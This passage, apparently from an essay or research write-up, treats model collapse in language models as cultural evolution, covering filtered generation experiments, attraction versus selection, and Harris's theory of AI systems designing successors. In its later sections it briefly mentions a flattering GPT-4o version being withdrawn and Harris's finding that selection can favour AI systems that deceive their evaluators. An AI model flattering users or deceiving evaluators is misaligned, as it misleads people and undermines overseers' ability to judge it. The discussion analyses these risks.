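The main measure was systematic structure, which is high when sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For example, "Anna sent a card to Tom" and "The clerk sent a bill to the tenant" describe the same kind of event with the same arrangement of parts. Human-written text scored 0.43 on average.

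| Generation | No filter | Random filter | Task-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Structure rose at first even without a filter, so learner bias can produce useful structure before it becomes destructive. During the later decline, the five unfiltered runs grew more alike instead of diverging, and all ended between 0.29 and 0.33, so the decline wasn't drift. Discarding text at random made no significant difference, so the gap of 0.15 between the random and task-based filters is a reasonable estimate of what selection contributed.

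To test whether the early rise came from models tidying up irregular human text, the researchers repeated the unfiltered loop with artificial text that was perfectly regular from the start. Structure still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. The judge belonged to the same family as the generator and might have preferred text like its own, so they also tried Flan-T5-XL, a model from another family, as the judge. Structure still ended at 0.47. Using Mistral-7B as the generator gave similar results, with structure ending at 0.34 without a filter and 0.47 with the task-based one.

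The task-based filter also preserved an ability it didn't directly test. On a benchmark that requires models to interpret new combinations of familiar words, accuracy fell from 34% to 21% without a filter but rose to 41% with this one. The filter slowed other losses but didn't stop them. The number of different words in use fell from about 28,400 to 14,200 without a filter, and to 22,800 with it.

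The filtered chain may not be stable, because its structure fell from 0.51 to 0.48 by the tenth generation. It also scored above human text, so a higher score isn't always better. When the researchers made the generator favour probable words more strongly, structure ended at only 0.39 despite the filter. They measured structure only in English. They also combined the three tasks into one score, so we can't tell which task produced the effect. Unlike the people in the language experiments, the judge didn't take part in a conversation.

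### Attraction or selection?

Sperber and the cognitive scientist Nicolas Claidière argue that attraction explains most cultural stability. The unfiltered chains are good evidence for attraction in language models, because they ended up nearly the same whether they started from natural or perfectly regular text.

*The cultural evolution of technology* makes the opposing case that human tools are finely adapted to local conditions, which is hard to explain by tendencies that all human minds share. If such tendencies determined how people make boats, we would expect similar boats on a calm river and a rough sea. Computer programs that have to pass tests are more like boats than fairy tales, because the tests can require a form that no learner finds natural.

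Both forces can act at once. Suppose curators favour a correct but unusual form over an easier one with strength *s*, and each new learner then turns a fraction *c* of the unusual form into the easy one. If the unusual form has a share *p*, its next share is

p′ = (1 − c)(p + s·p(1 − p)),

which settles at

p = 1 − c / (s(1 − c)).

With *s* = 0.5, the unusual form keeps a 78% share if learners convert a tenth of it each generation, and a 33% share if they convert a quarter. If they convert a third or more, it disappears. When learners can rebuild both forms reliably, *c* is close to zero and curators decide which form prevails, even if no copy matches the previous one word for word. Selection therefore doesn't need exact copying, as long as copying preserves the difference that curators select for.

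In the *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* experiment, the two forces acted against each other on English verbs. The models increasingly replaced irregular past tenses with regular ones such as "swimmed". Without a filter, the share of regular forms in a test set rose from 62% to 87%. With the task-based filter, it rose to only 71%, so selection prevented almost two thirds of the increase. Rarer verbs changed first, while "went" stayed mostly unchanged until the tenth generation.

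Selection and attraction are also hard to separate over longer periods, because learners can acquire their biases from culture. Jansson describes goals, skills and norms as filters that people pick up and apply to what they meet next. A language model's biases also come partly from its training text. If curators in one generation favour confident explanations, later models may turn hesitant explanations into confident ones without any curator. The apparent attraction in those models would then be the result of earlier selection.

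### Where the analogy breaks down

Developers can ask a model for the variants they want, such as harder problems, rarer subjects or answers in a particular style, instead of waiting for them to appear. One instruction can change millions of outputs. Potters also innovate on purpose, so this is partly a difference of degree. But it matters when explaining an improvement, because selection can't account for gains that were present before anyone filtered the answers.

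Developers can also copy weights exactly, which never happens in Henrich's model. With *a* = 7 and *b* = 2, a group of ten learners loses 1.2 units of skill per generation, even though at least one learner surpasses the expert in about 26% of generations. The group declines because in the other 74%, all ten learners are worse than the expert, who is gone. A developer can go back to the old model whenever all ten new ones are worse, so its best model would improve in about one round out of four and never get worse. This requires a reliable test of which model is better, but a developer with such a test needs far fewer candidates than a human population needs learners.

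Exact copying also matters in Harris's theory of AI systems that design their successors. Genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but redesigns need not be, so Harris models evolution as a branching tree that never returns to an earlier point. People decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive, which is its fitness, but they don't decide what the descendants will be like. If each system designs only one successor, and every successor is worse than its designer, fitness falls in each generation and people have no alternatives to select from.

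Even when there is a choice, the fittest system may not have the most descendants in the long run. Suppose system A has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while system B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's line is twice as large as B's after one generation, the same size after two, and half as large after three. The long-run growth rate of a line, which Harris calls its lineage exponent, therefore matters more than its founder's fitness, but a laboratory that judges models only by their current scores would pick A.

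Harris's convergence proof requires some chance of a "locked" copy. It isn't enough for every system to have some minimum chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, because that sets a lower bound on long-run growth but average fitness can still fluctuate forever. Mutation makes the locked-copy condition hard for genes to meet, but developers could meet it by copying weights exactly. The theory leaves out communication between the systems and doesn't let them adapt their designs to how people behave.

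A laboratory can also change its selection criterion, which natural selection cannot do. OpenAI did something like this when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Changing the criterion makes the loop easier to correct but harder to predict, and it helps only if people notice what has gone wrong. Harris shows that if deceiving evaluators adds to a system's fitness, selection will favour deception along with real capability. He suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgement, which is easier for capabilities than for values.

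Finally, curators learn from the models they judge. The comparison with breeding fails here, because a sheep doesn't change what its breeder wants. Dual-inheritance theory does cover this kind of feedback, as between dairy farming and the genes for digesting lactose. Someone who has learned from chatbots what a good explanation sounds like may come to prefer explanations that sound like a chatbot. If so, that person is no longer a fully external verifier, even though no one has trained them to approve of anything.
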